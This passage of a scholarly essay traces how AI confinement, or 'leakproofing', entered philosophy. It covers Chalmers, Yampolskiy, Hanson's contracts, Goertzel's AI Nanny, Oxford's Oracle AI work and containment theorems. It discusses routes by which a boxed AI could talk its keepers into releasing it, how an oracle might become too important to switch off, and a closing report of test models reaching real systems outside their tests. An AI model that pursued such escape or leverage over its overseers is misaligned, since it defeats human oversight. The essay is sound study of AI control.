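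Even on Chalmers's view, the one hidden fact is important, because inhabitants who do not know that they have keepers cannot complain to them, ask for release or refuse to take part. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. Keepers who asked for consent to a safety test would have to tell the AI about the test, and its good behaviour would then be much weaker evidence that it is safe. Concealment is therefore the hardest wrong to remove from Chalmers's plan.

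### Precaution and its limits

Bradley and Saad (2025) say in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that morally acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Confinement is a precaution against the threat to humanity, but it risks mistreating the confined system.

Defenders of confinement can reply that moral standing does not guarantee freedom. Governments quarantine people who have done nothing wrong when the danger to others is great enough, and a hostile superintelligence would be far more dangerous than an infectious traveller. Bostrom and Shulman accept a version of this reasoning, saying that extra protective measures may be necessary during a critical period, until society has law enforcement that can deal with misaligned AIs. But they add that AIs restricted for public safety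 may be owed compensation, and that the case for it is especially strong once intense safety measures are no longer needed. If copies were saved, people could later compensate even the systems they had shut down.

Quarantine is defensible partly because it is temporary. Chalmers's plan allows for release, whereas Yampolskiy would keep every AI confined permanently while people benefited from its intelligence. If the AI is conscious, this amounts to a life sentence with labour for a being that has committed no offence. Yampolskiy rejects part of this premise elsewhere. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Fox (2013) call it misguided to assign rights to all intelligent machines, whether less or more capable than humans. But even if not *all* intelligent machines have rights, a conscious one could still have some claim against permanent confinement.

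A confined AI's moral claim may grow with the danger it poses. On some accounts, a being's potential adds to its moral status, as a baby's does. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a system has more potential the less it has to change to become superintelligent. Their example with the most potential is a full-fledged AI "confined to a limited virtual reality box". It would only have to be released to become superintelligent, which is also why its keepers fear it.

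Precaution excuses some of the three wrongs more than others. It gives a strong reason for isolation and, while testing lasts, for hiding, but a much weaker reason for ending a population whose state the keepers could save. It also does not require the inhabitants to be unhappy, since the makers control their surroundings and could make a sealed world pleasant.

A pleasant world is a poor test, though, because keepers want to know how an AI behaves when it is frightened, short of resources or able to gain by hurting others, and they can find out only by putting it in those situations. In *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated humans to study their reactions, and says this would be horrific if they were conscious. A safety test would have a better purpose and could be much milder, but its designers would still have to decide how much suffering they may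 cause.

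## Contracts and an AI guardian as substitutes for confinement

Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel, the other two commentators who wrote mainly about negotiating the singularity, both looked for ways to stay safe without confining an AI. Hanson, an economist, would have people and machines live under the same law. Goertzel, an AI researcher, would put one AI in charge of preventing more powerful ones.

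### Machines as a younger generation

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, Hanson (2012) defines our descendants as all things that originate from us and take their form from us. By this definition, future AIs are a younger generation, and Chalmers's fears about them are those an older generation usually has, that the young will take its resources and abandon its values.

Old people are often in a weak bargaining position, because their abilities decline and later generations tend to be more capable. In rich countries they live on savings, and strangers usually honour their claims, although crime, fraud, taxation and hyperinflation sometimes reduce what they get. Hanson proposes that people prepare for superintelligence in the same way, with retirement contracts that let them save for a time when they can no longer earn. He would deal with values through bequest contracts,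 in which the old leave money to the young on condition that the young keep specific loyalties.

Modest savings could grow large. At 5 per cent interest, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century. Hanson also thinks a new era of growth might double the economy every few months, compared with about every 15 years over the last century. Savings that doubled every three months would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years, provided the law protecting them survived that long amid such rapid change.

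The plan for values has less behind it. Hanson admits that the law enforces few bequest terms of this kind, out of a distaste for letting "dead hands" control the future. His claim to have many successful historical analogies on his side is therefore much stronger for pensions than for loyalty that somebody has paid for. (Awret's introduction adds that the contracts would oblige an AI++ to upload us, but Hanson's article contains no such proposal.)

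### Why the stronger party would pay

A pension is safe only if those who could take it have a reason not to. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a blog post about Hanson's idea, starts from a calculation in which powerful machines would take a human's property if it was worth more to them, after the cost of stealing it, than anything the human might produce with it. On that basis, people who could no longer produce much would lose everything.

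Hanson thinks theft would have a further cost. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs will rely on contract law in their dealings with one another.
2. Human savings and bequests will depend on the same law.
3. If AIs break their contracts with humans, other violations may follow, and the whole practice may unravel.
4. So AIs have a reason to honour human claims, even if humans cannot enforce them.

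Suppose that humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, and that a collapse of contract law would cost the AIs 20 per cent of theirs. The AIs could then expect to gain from taking the human share only if the chance of causing a collapse were below about 5 per cent. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why the AIs might leave us alone even if they didn't care about us.

The third step is the weak point. If AIs could agree to cancel every human claim and no others, none of them would need to worry about its own contracts. Hanson's first response to Chalmers's article, the blog post *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), gives advice that would make it harder to single out humans in this way. He wants humans and robots to live "intermingled, and not segregated", so that many alliances of interest include both, and he wants institutions to minimise formal differences in how they treat the two.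 An AI with human business partners would lose something if other AIs seized human property.

This advice counts against isolating machines, and it is the closest Hanson comes to a view on the subject in his responses to Chalmers. Confinement segregates AIs from humans and treats the two very differently. A confined AI also can't trade or own property in our world, so it never acquires a stake in our law.

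Humans could still lose their savings without anyone breaking a contract. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2*, the blog post in which Hanson announced his article, imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, and added that a little hyperinflation could make human wealth disappear. Hanson had noticed a related danger in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which compared robots to immigrants and acknowledged that a large number of newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn its laws.

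### Chalmers's two objections

Chalmers wrote a footnote to the target article with the 2009 post in mind. He says there that if an AI is much more powerful than us and has sufficiently different values, its laws may protect us no better than our laws protect ants.

Chalmers replies that the gap in power between AI+ systems and humans is far larger than the gap between young and old. As a result, he argues, humans may not have enough to offer AI+ systems to outweigh what those systems could gain in other ways, and the systems may have little incentive to respect the existing human legal system. He thinks the history of contact between indigenous and invading societies tends to show that even values quite like ours might not be enough.

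Hanson offered an answer to the first problem in a 2009 post, before Chalmers raised it. He says that once robots are vastly more capable than people, our situation will be like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need low prices and neighbours who respect their property, not skills that the locals want. So humans would pay with wealth they already owned, but they would own it only for as long as the AIs recognised their title, which means the first problem is no longer separate from the second.

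On the second problem, Hanson concedes that contracts might not work in every scenario and cites Chalmers's footnote. But he considers contracts far easier, safer and more workable than building AI whose makers can prove that it and all its successors will always have benign values. Chalmers, however, had called such a proof an ideal and thought it optimistic to expect one for the first AI+. His practical advice was to get the values of the first generation as nearly right as possible, and Hanson does not show that contracts are safer than that.

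Much depends on how many powerful AIs there are. Many roughly equal AIs would need some way to settle disputes, and might well keep our system for doing so. But a single AI++ far ahead of everyone else would not need any partner's trust, so the threat of that system unravelling would not matter to it.

Whether the contracts work also depends on what the AIs want. The target article mentions a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed to value the destruction of the planet above all else, and no pension fund could pay such a system enough to deter it. Chalmers concludes that even on Hanson's route it is crucial for the values and motives of AI systems to fall within an appropriate range. This seems right, although the range may be fairly wide. AIs under Hanson's law need not like us, as long as trading is the easiest way for them to get what they want.

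AIs that merely traded with us might still be poor company. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another blog post responding to Hanson, argues that AI that wanted what is good for us would in principle be far better. Hanson's argument is about which kind of AI people can realistically get.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to a singularity. Goertzel's article for the symposium, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), proposes building such a defeater, an "AI Nanny" of mildly superhuman intelligence. It would either prevent a singularity permanently or delay it until people understood how to bring about a good one.

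Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had already described the system in some detail. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which makes it an AI+. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots, as well as links to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its makers would give it goals that required it to:

- leave those goals unchanged
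- avoid any rapid change in its own intelligence
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
- listen to thoughtful people who suspect that it has misunderstood its goals.

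Goertzel calls the AI nanny "odious", and thinks the same of government. He also says the figure of 200 years is somewhat arbitrary. But he wants a guardian because he believes that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He opposes a permanent ban on new technology, so he wants the guardian to be temporary.

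Goertzel's case also depends on a nanny being much easier to build than an AI that would reliably launch a good singularity. He finds this plausible because he thinks the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically improves itself, and the nanny would not radically improve itself. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.

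Their objection has force because a system that never changes its goals has to start with the right ones. Goertzel admits that there is no perfect way to specify them, and that the nanny might even misinterpret the instruction to consider that it is misinterpreting its instructions. He answers only "Oops" when he considers what would happen if somebody found a fatal flaw soon after the nanny took control, when it was too late to undo it.

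### A nanny that arrives too late

Chalmers thinks the idea deserves serious consideration, but he expects ordinary AI to have reached level *n* + 1 by the time there is a nanny at level *n*, because a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. A reader had already made a similar complaint in a comment on Goertzel's 2011 essay, under the heading "Too slow".

Goertzel considers how an AI nanny would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself. He compares the nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This is a fair answer if the nanny is already in charge, but Chalmers asks what happens if somebody else finishes their AI first.

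Whether the nanny comes too late depends on how much longer it takes to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, and on how long ordinary AI takes to reach the next level. Suppose the nanny takes four extra years. If each level takes ordinary AI ten years, the nanny has six years to prevent level *n* + 1. If each level takes two years, ordinary AI is already two levels ahead when the nanny is ready. Chalmers assumes, without argument, that the extra work takes at least as long as one level does.

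An intelligence explosion would make his assumption more plausible, however, because the levels would come faster and faster. The nanny would have the best chance if it arrived before the levels sped up. But Goertzel wants it to be much more intelligent than humans so that it can outwit anyone who tries to evade it. A less intelligent nanny could be ready sooner but would be worse at the job.

Chalmers allows that enormous coordination might solve the problem, perhaps through a worldwide Manhattan Project with far more resources than any competitor, but he doubts that this is feasible. Goertzel also cites the Manhattan Project, as evidence of what people can achieve when they try hard enough, and he expects governments to cooperate more readily once the dangers are obvious. The original project is an awkward precedent for both men because it was an effort to win a war, whereas a worldwide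 AI nanny would require rivals to build the world's most powerful machine together.

Coordination on that scale might also seem to make the nanny unnecessary, because governments that can stop every competing project are already doing much of its job. One could reply on Goertzel's behalf that they would have to keep this up only until the nanny was ready, which he thinks might take a couple of decades. That is far less demanding than 200 years of policing by humans.

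But Chalmers warns that a single "rogue breakaway project" during those decades, before the nanny was complete, could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried to build a nanny. He doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the joint project would teach many people how to build an AI+, and any who left could build one without the restraints. Another is that somebody else's AI could take over the surveillance network and the robots.

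Goertzel mentions that one party could avoid most of the negotiation by installing an AI nanny without asking anyone's permission. Other governments would have good reason to see this as an attempt to take over the world, and a suspicion that it was coming might start the race that the nanny was supposed to prevent.

### How the substitutes compare with confinement

Awret reads Goertzel as wanting internal as well as external constraints, and in this the nanny proposal differs from the other two. The table compares all three on more practical points.

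| | Confinement | Hanson's contracts | Goertzel's nanny |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to value | Nothing in particular while the barrier holds | Things that it can get most easily by trading under a shared law | Exactly what its makers intended, for up to 200 years |
| Coordination among humans | One project can do it alone | Countries have to extend property and contract law to AIs and keep enforcing it | Major powers have to cooperate, or one has to impose the nanny on the rest |
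| If one project stays outside | Its AI is free, and the confined ones do nothing to stop it | The others can restrain its AI unless it is stronger than all of them together | Its AI may make the nanny obsolete if it comes first; otherwise the nanny can stop it |

Confinement is easier to start than contracts or an AI guardian, since a cautious laboratory can confine its own system without anyone else's consent. But because the laboratory acts alone, confinement protects people only from that laboratory's AI. Yampolskiy hopes it will provide extra time, but a less careful competitor gets that time too.

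Hanson's scheme can survive some AIs outside it. It becomes unsafe when one AI grows so powerful that the rest cannot punish it, which an intelligence explosion might cause. Goertzel's nanny would prevent this if it came first, and it is the only one of the three approaches designed to deal with other people's AI. This is an advantage over confinement, but Goertzel's proposal gives a single AI more access to our world than any other proposal in the symposium does.

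People would want to test an AI nanny before giving it much power, and Goertzel agrees that they should first learn how it behaves in practice. Chalmers's precautions for testing an AI in a virtual world would not suit a nanny, because its makers could not test it properly while keeping it ignorant of humans. It has to understand people well enough to anticipate what they will build and what a majority would oppose. Its makers would therefore have to decide whether to give it control of the world by watching how it behaved when it knew what they hoped to see.

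## How confinement reached academic philosophy

Hanson and Goertzel had published versions of their proposals online before writing for the journal. Before 2010, people also discussed confinement mostly online. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, a chapter in a volume on the philosophy and theory of AI, calls it a common theme in singularity discussion forums. He traces the idea to thinkers such as Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, who suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could safely study and use their output.

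### What Chalmers took from earlier writers

Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the singularity, but he listed a few exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000.

He cites none of these people in his section on confinement. Its footnotes cite two papers of his own, a science fiction novel and two web documents: Yudkowsky's page on the AI-box role-plays and the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length guide to giving AI good values. Yudkowsky's page is the only source he gives on whether a confined AI could talk its way out.

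Elsewhere he cites a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, but only for the history of the word "singularity" and a predicted date. The essay also contains an argument against confinement, which Yampolskiy quotes. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years for the prisoners would be about five minutes for the masters. Vinge argues that, given years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

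Vinge published the worry about persuasion 17 years before Chalmers's article. But Vinge's prisoner can talk to its keepers and, being human, already understands how people think. Chalmers goes further and asks what would happen if the keepers took away both advantages.

Confinement already had an academic literature in computer science. Chalmers does not cite Lampson's 1973 paper, which Yampolskiy introduced to the exchange in his symposium paper.

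### Whether the 2009 talk was more hopeful

A reader who discussed the article online in 2010 thought that Chalmers had toned down his ideas about isolation since his Singularity Summit talk the previous October. Reports of the talk partly support this. According to Wood's summary, Chalmers said that simulated evolution was the safest route to superintelligence because people could control the effects of the explosion, and that the simulated world had to be leakproof. In the article, he describes a leakproof world as an unattainable ideal.

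The New Atlantis, a magazine that covered the talk live, also reported that Chalmers called it impractical to constrain the intelligences we create, because they are so hard to predict. He preferred ongoing control, in which people would monitor new intelligences and terminate undesirable ones. By 2010 he was writing more about an AI's values than about its confinement, and he thought terminating a simulation of conscious systems would be a form of genocide.

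Confinement also became less central to his plan. In the talk, Popular Science reports, he rejected brain emulation as the path to superintelligence. But in 2010 his first maxim was to begin with human-based AI if possible, and virtual worlds were mainly a precaution for other kinds of AI.

However, the change was smaller than the reader's remark implies. According to Wood, Chalmers already warned in the talk that a superintelligence might manipulate its keepers, and Darren Reynolds's comment suggests that Chalmers also made the point about pointlessness there.

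The clearest change concerns termination, which had drawn an objection within two days of the talk. Martin Budden commented on Wood's post that he found the idea of caging an intelligence repugnant, "no matter how gilded the cage", and that the plan to terminate undesirable intelligences left him speechless. Wood replied that nobody thinks twice about closing a spreadsheet. He expected people to become uneasy about closing programs as they became more intelligent, but he thought the same unease would arise with every way of developing AI. Another commenter, Peter Jackson, said that only sentience, not intelligence, raised ethical questions, and that gut reactions would not settle them.

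Blog readers debated the moral objection to confinement in these 2009 comments, but neither Chalmers nor Awret reports such an objection in any of the 26 commentaries. There is no evidence that Chalmers read the comments.

### What philosophers made of it

Chalmers later discussed the subject at West Point and at several universities, including New York University, Oxford and the City University of New York, so some philosophers met his ideas before the article appeared. Someone who heard the talk at the City University's Graduate Center, and hoped it would prompt discussion, wrote *The Singularity and Simulation* for a philosophy blog. The post suggests that if AI soon leads to AI+, we may have some evidence that we do not live in a simulation, because simulated people would themselves be AI.

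Chalmers had described a virtual world with an AI inside and people outside, and several of the symposium's philosophers asked whether we might be the ones inside. As far as Chalmers's and Awret's surveys show, none of the nine academic philosophers among the commentators discussed how to confine an AI. Yampolskiy and Heylighen, who did, came from other fields.

An announcement that circulated online before the symposium named eight authors who had agreed to take part. Dennett, Prinz, McDermott and Kurzweil contributed, but the philosophers Ned Block and Paul Churchland, the novelist Robert Sawyer and the technology writer Kevin Kelly published nothing in either issue. Block might have strengthened the debate about simulated minds, since Chalmers names him among the philosophers sympathetic to the view that only living things can be conscious. Sawyer had the closest connection with confinement,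 because Chalmers cites his novel *Calculating God* in a footnote to illustrate how the inhabitants of a world might look for evidence that somebody designed it.

### Other academic work in 2012

Philosophers could also read about confinement that year in a chapter by Yampolskiy, which is mainly about the fear that a superintelligence might lack common sense. For instance, it might kill everyone if told to make all people happy, since nobody would then be unhappy. Yampolskiy reviews confinement as one of many remedies and reports that researchers generally agree nobody could maintain it. He credits Chalmers with the idea of a "leakproof" singularity and calls Chalmers's discussion "an excellent introduction to the state-of-the-art thinking in the field".

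Yampolskiy's summary nevertheless leaves out much of the argument. He writes that Chalmers considers confinement impossible because any useful information we extract from the AI will affect us, "defeating the purpose of confinement". He omits the step from a leak of information to the release of the system.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, approached the subject differently. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is about "Oracle AI", a confined system that only answers questions in text. It cites Chalmers's 2010 article only on how AI might accelerate its own development, and cites Yudkowsky on whether a boxed AI could persuade people to release it. A longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2012, analyses the same problem more thoroughly.

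The Oxford paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, takes a view close to Chalmers's. It holds that a box alone would not make a superintelligence safe, but that imperfect precautions are worth having, and that a well-designed physical barrier would stop every kind of escape except by manipulating people. It also raises a danger that Chalmers does not discuss, which is that an oracle might become so important to the economy or to society that nobody would dare to turn it off, whatever it did. Such a system would have great power over us even if its keepers never released it.

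The paper's most distinctive argument is that designers would have to specify far less for an oracle than for an autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This argument is persuasive for questions with short factual answers but less persuasive for advice. An oracle that a government consults about an epidemic has to choose which of many true things to mention, and the same groups would disagree about the choice.

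In a footnote, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also answers the kind of objection that Heylighen raised. The paper points out that an AI can have a body inside its box and still have no contact with the outside world except through questions.

Bostrom was therefore writing about confinement at the time of the symposium, but his symposium article with Shulman was about how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. Given the Oxford work, confinement would probably have reached academic philosophy at about this time even without the two special issues.

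The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* still made a difference, because its readers included philosophers of mind who might never have opened a book about AI risk. Chalmers's argument, which it published in 2010, set out the leak of information outwards, the release of the system and the leak of information inwards as separate steps. His term, "leakproofing", has been less influential. Yampolskiy used it in the title of his symposium paper, but the Oxford researchers wrote about "boxing", and some later authors prefer "containment".

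### *Superintelligence* and the reprints

Bostrom discussed the subject at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Alfonseca and colleagues' summary, he divides methods of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which is meant to give it goals that are good for people. The table lists his eight methods alongside the nearest ideas in Chalmers's article.

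| Bostrom's method | What it involves | Nearest idea in Chalmers's article |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Containing the AI physically or restricting its information | Virtual worlds with no exits and minimal input |
| Incentives | Making the AI depend on rewards that humans control | Rewards during learning, though to shape values |
| Stunting | Using inferior hardware or data | Limits on the AI's capacities, or a slower simulation |
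| Tripwires | Shutting the AI down automatically if it becomes too dangerous | Isolating or slowing systems with undesirable properties |
| Direct specification | Programming ethical principles | Programming values directly |
| Domesticity | Teaching the AI to stay within certain limits | An aversion to creating successors |
| Indirect normativity | Giving the AI a procedure for choosing better moral rules | Making the AI value the fulfilment of human values |
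| Augmentation | Adding AI to a benign system such as a human brain | Human-based AI first |

The two lists overlap a good deal, but Bostrom need not have taken his from Chalmers. Both men knew the same earlier discussions, and Bostrom had already worked on boxing with Armstrong and Sandberg. Bostrom also reaches the same dilemma as Chalmers. As Alfonseca and colleagues describe it, complete isolation would give up a superintelligence's enormous potential benefits, while even a minimal communication channel could not be guaranteed safe.

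In 2016, Susan Schneider, one of the symposium's commentators, included Chalmers's target article in the second edition of her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. Awret's book of the symposium came out the same year. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers returned to simulated minds for a wider audience and worked out the moral questions he had barely touched in 2010.

Reprints show that editors thought the article worth reading, but references in later work are better evidence of whether readers took up its argument about confinement. In a 2021 computer science journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's symposium paper for the rule that nobody should ever release an AI. They also cite the paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, Bostrom's book and a 2016 conference paper on containment that Yampolskiy wrote with James Babcock and János Kramár. They do not cite Chalmers.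 One reference list is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but here the symposium's influence returned to computer science through its most technical paper.

### A mathematical argument against containment

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from their proof about harmful programs that total containment is impossible in principle, but this conclusion depends on an unusual definition. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, *and allows it to act otherwise*. A sealed box that nobody ever opens does not meet this definition, because it blocks harmless actions too. The theorem rules out a perfect method for deciding what to let through, but it leaves open whether people could build such a sealed box, which Chalmers called pointless.

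The theorem also has little to do with intelligence. Chalmers's argument gets stronger as the AI gets better at understanding people, whereas the theorem applies to any sufficiently general class of programs, including very unintelligent ones. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are still confident, for all practical purposes, that they are safe. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence, because modern systems adapt in ways that are hard to predict.

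The two arguments are connected in one way. Someone who shared Chalmers's worry about persuasion might want to replace the human gatekeeper with a program that nobody could persuade, but the theorem shows that no such program could judge every possible system correctly.

But keepers have only one system to judge. For one program with one input, the answer is either "harmful" or "harmless", so a program that always prints the correct word would get that case right. The difficulty is finding out which word is correct, and Turing's result doesn't show that this is impossible in any particular case. The result also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a closed program running on it must eventually halt or repeat itself. Checking which is possible in principle but would usually take far too long.

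Alfonseca and colleagues give a good example of the difference. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among very simple machines with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, yet mathematicians had identified those with fewer than five states. The leading five-state machine, which two researchers found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared, about 40 other machines still had to be ruled out to prove that it was the five-state busy beaver. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proof in 2024.

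Alfonseca and colleagues draw a more pessimistic lesson from busy beavers. The method needed to settle each case grows more complex without limit as the machines get larger, and a superintelligence would be vastly larger than a five-state machine. But how hard a program is to check also depends on its design, and even a long program can be easy to analyse if it was written for that purpose. This objection helps the AI's keepers most if they can design the AI to be checked. It helps much less if the AI is produced by simulated evolution, the method Chalmers favoured in 2009, because nobody writes the resulting programs.

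Alfonseca and colleagues add that we may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. By Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others do not. Again, this does not rule out recognising superintelligence in a particular system. But Chalmers thought that confinement had reasonable prospects only with early AI and AI+, so the people confining a system would need to notice when it had passed that stage.

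### The early stages

In 2026, developers disclosed that AI models under test had reached real systems outside their tests. Chalmers had hoped for an initial period in which people could observe early AI without giving it control over our world. These incidents count against assuming that early systems will stay confined simply because they are far less capable than an AI++. They do not test his full set of precautions, because today's developers train their models on human writing and communicate with them constantly.
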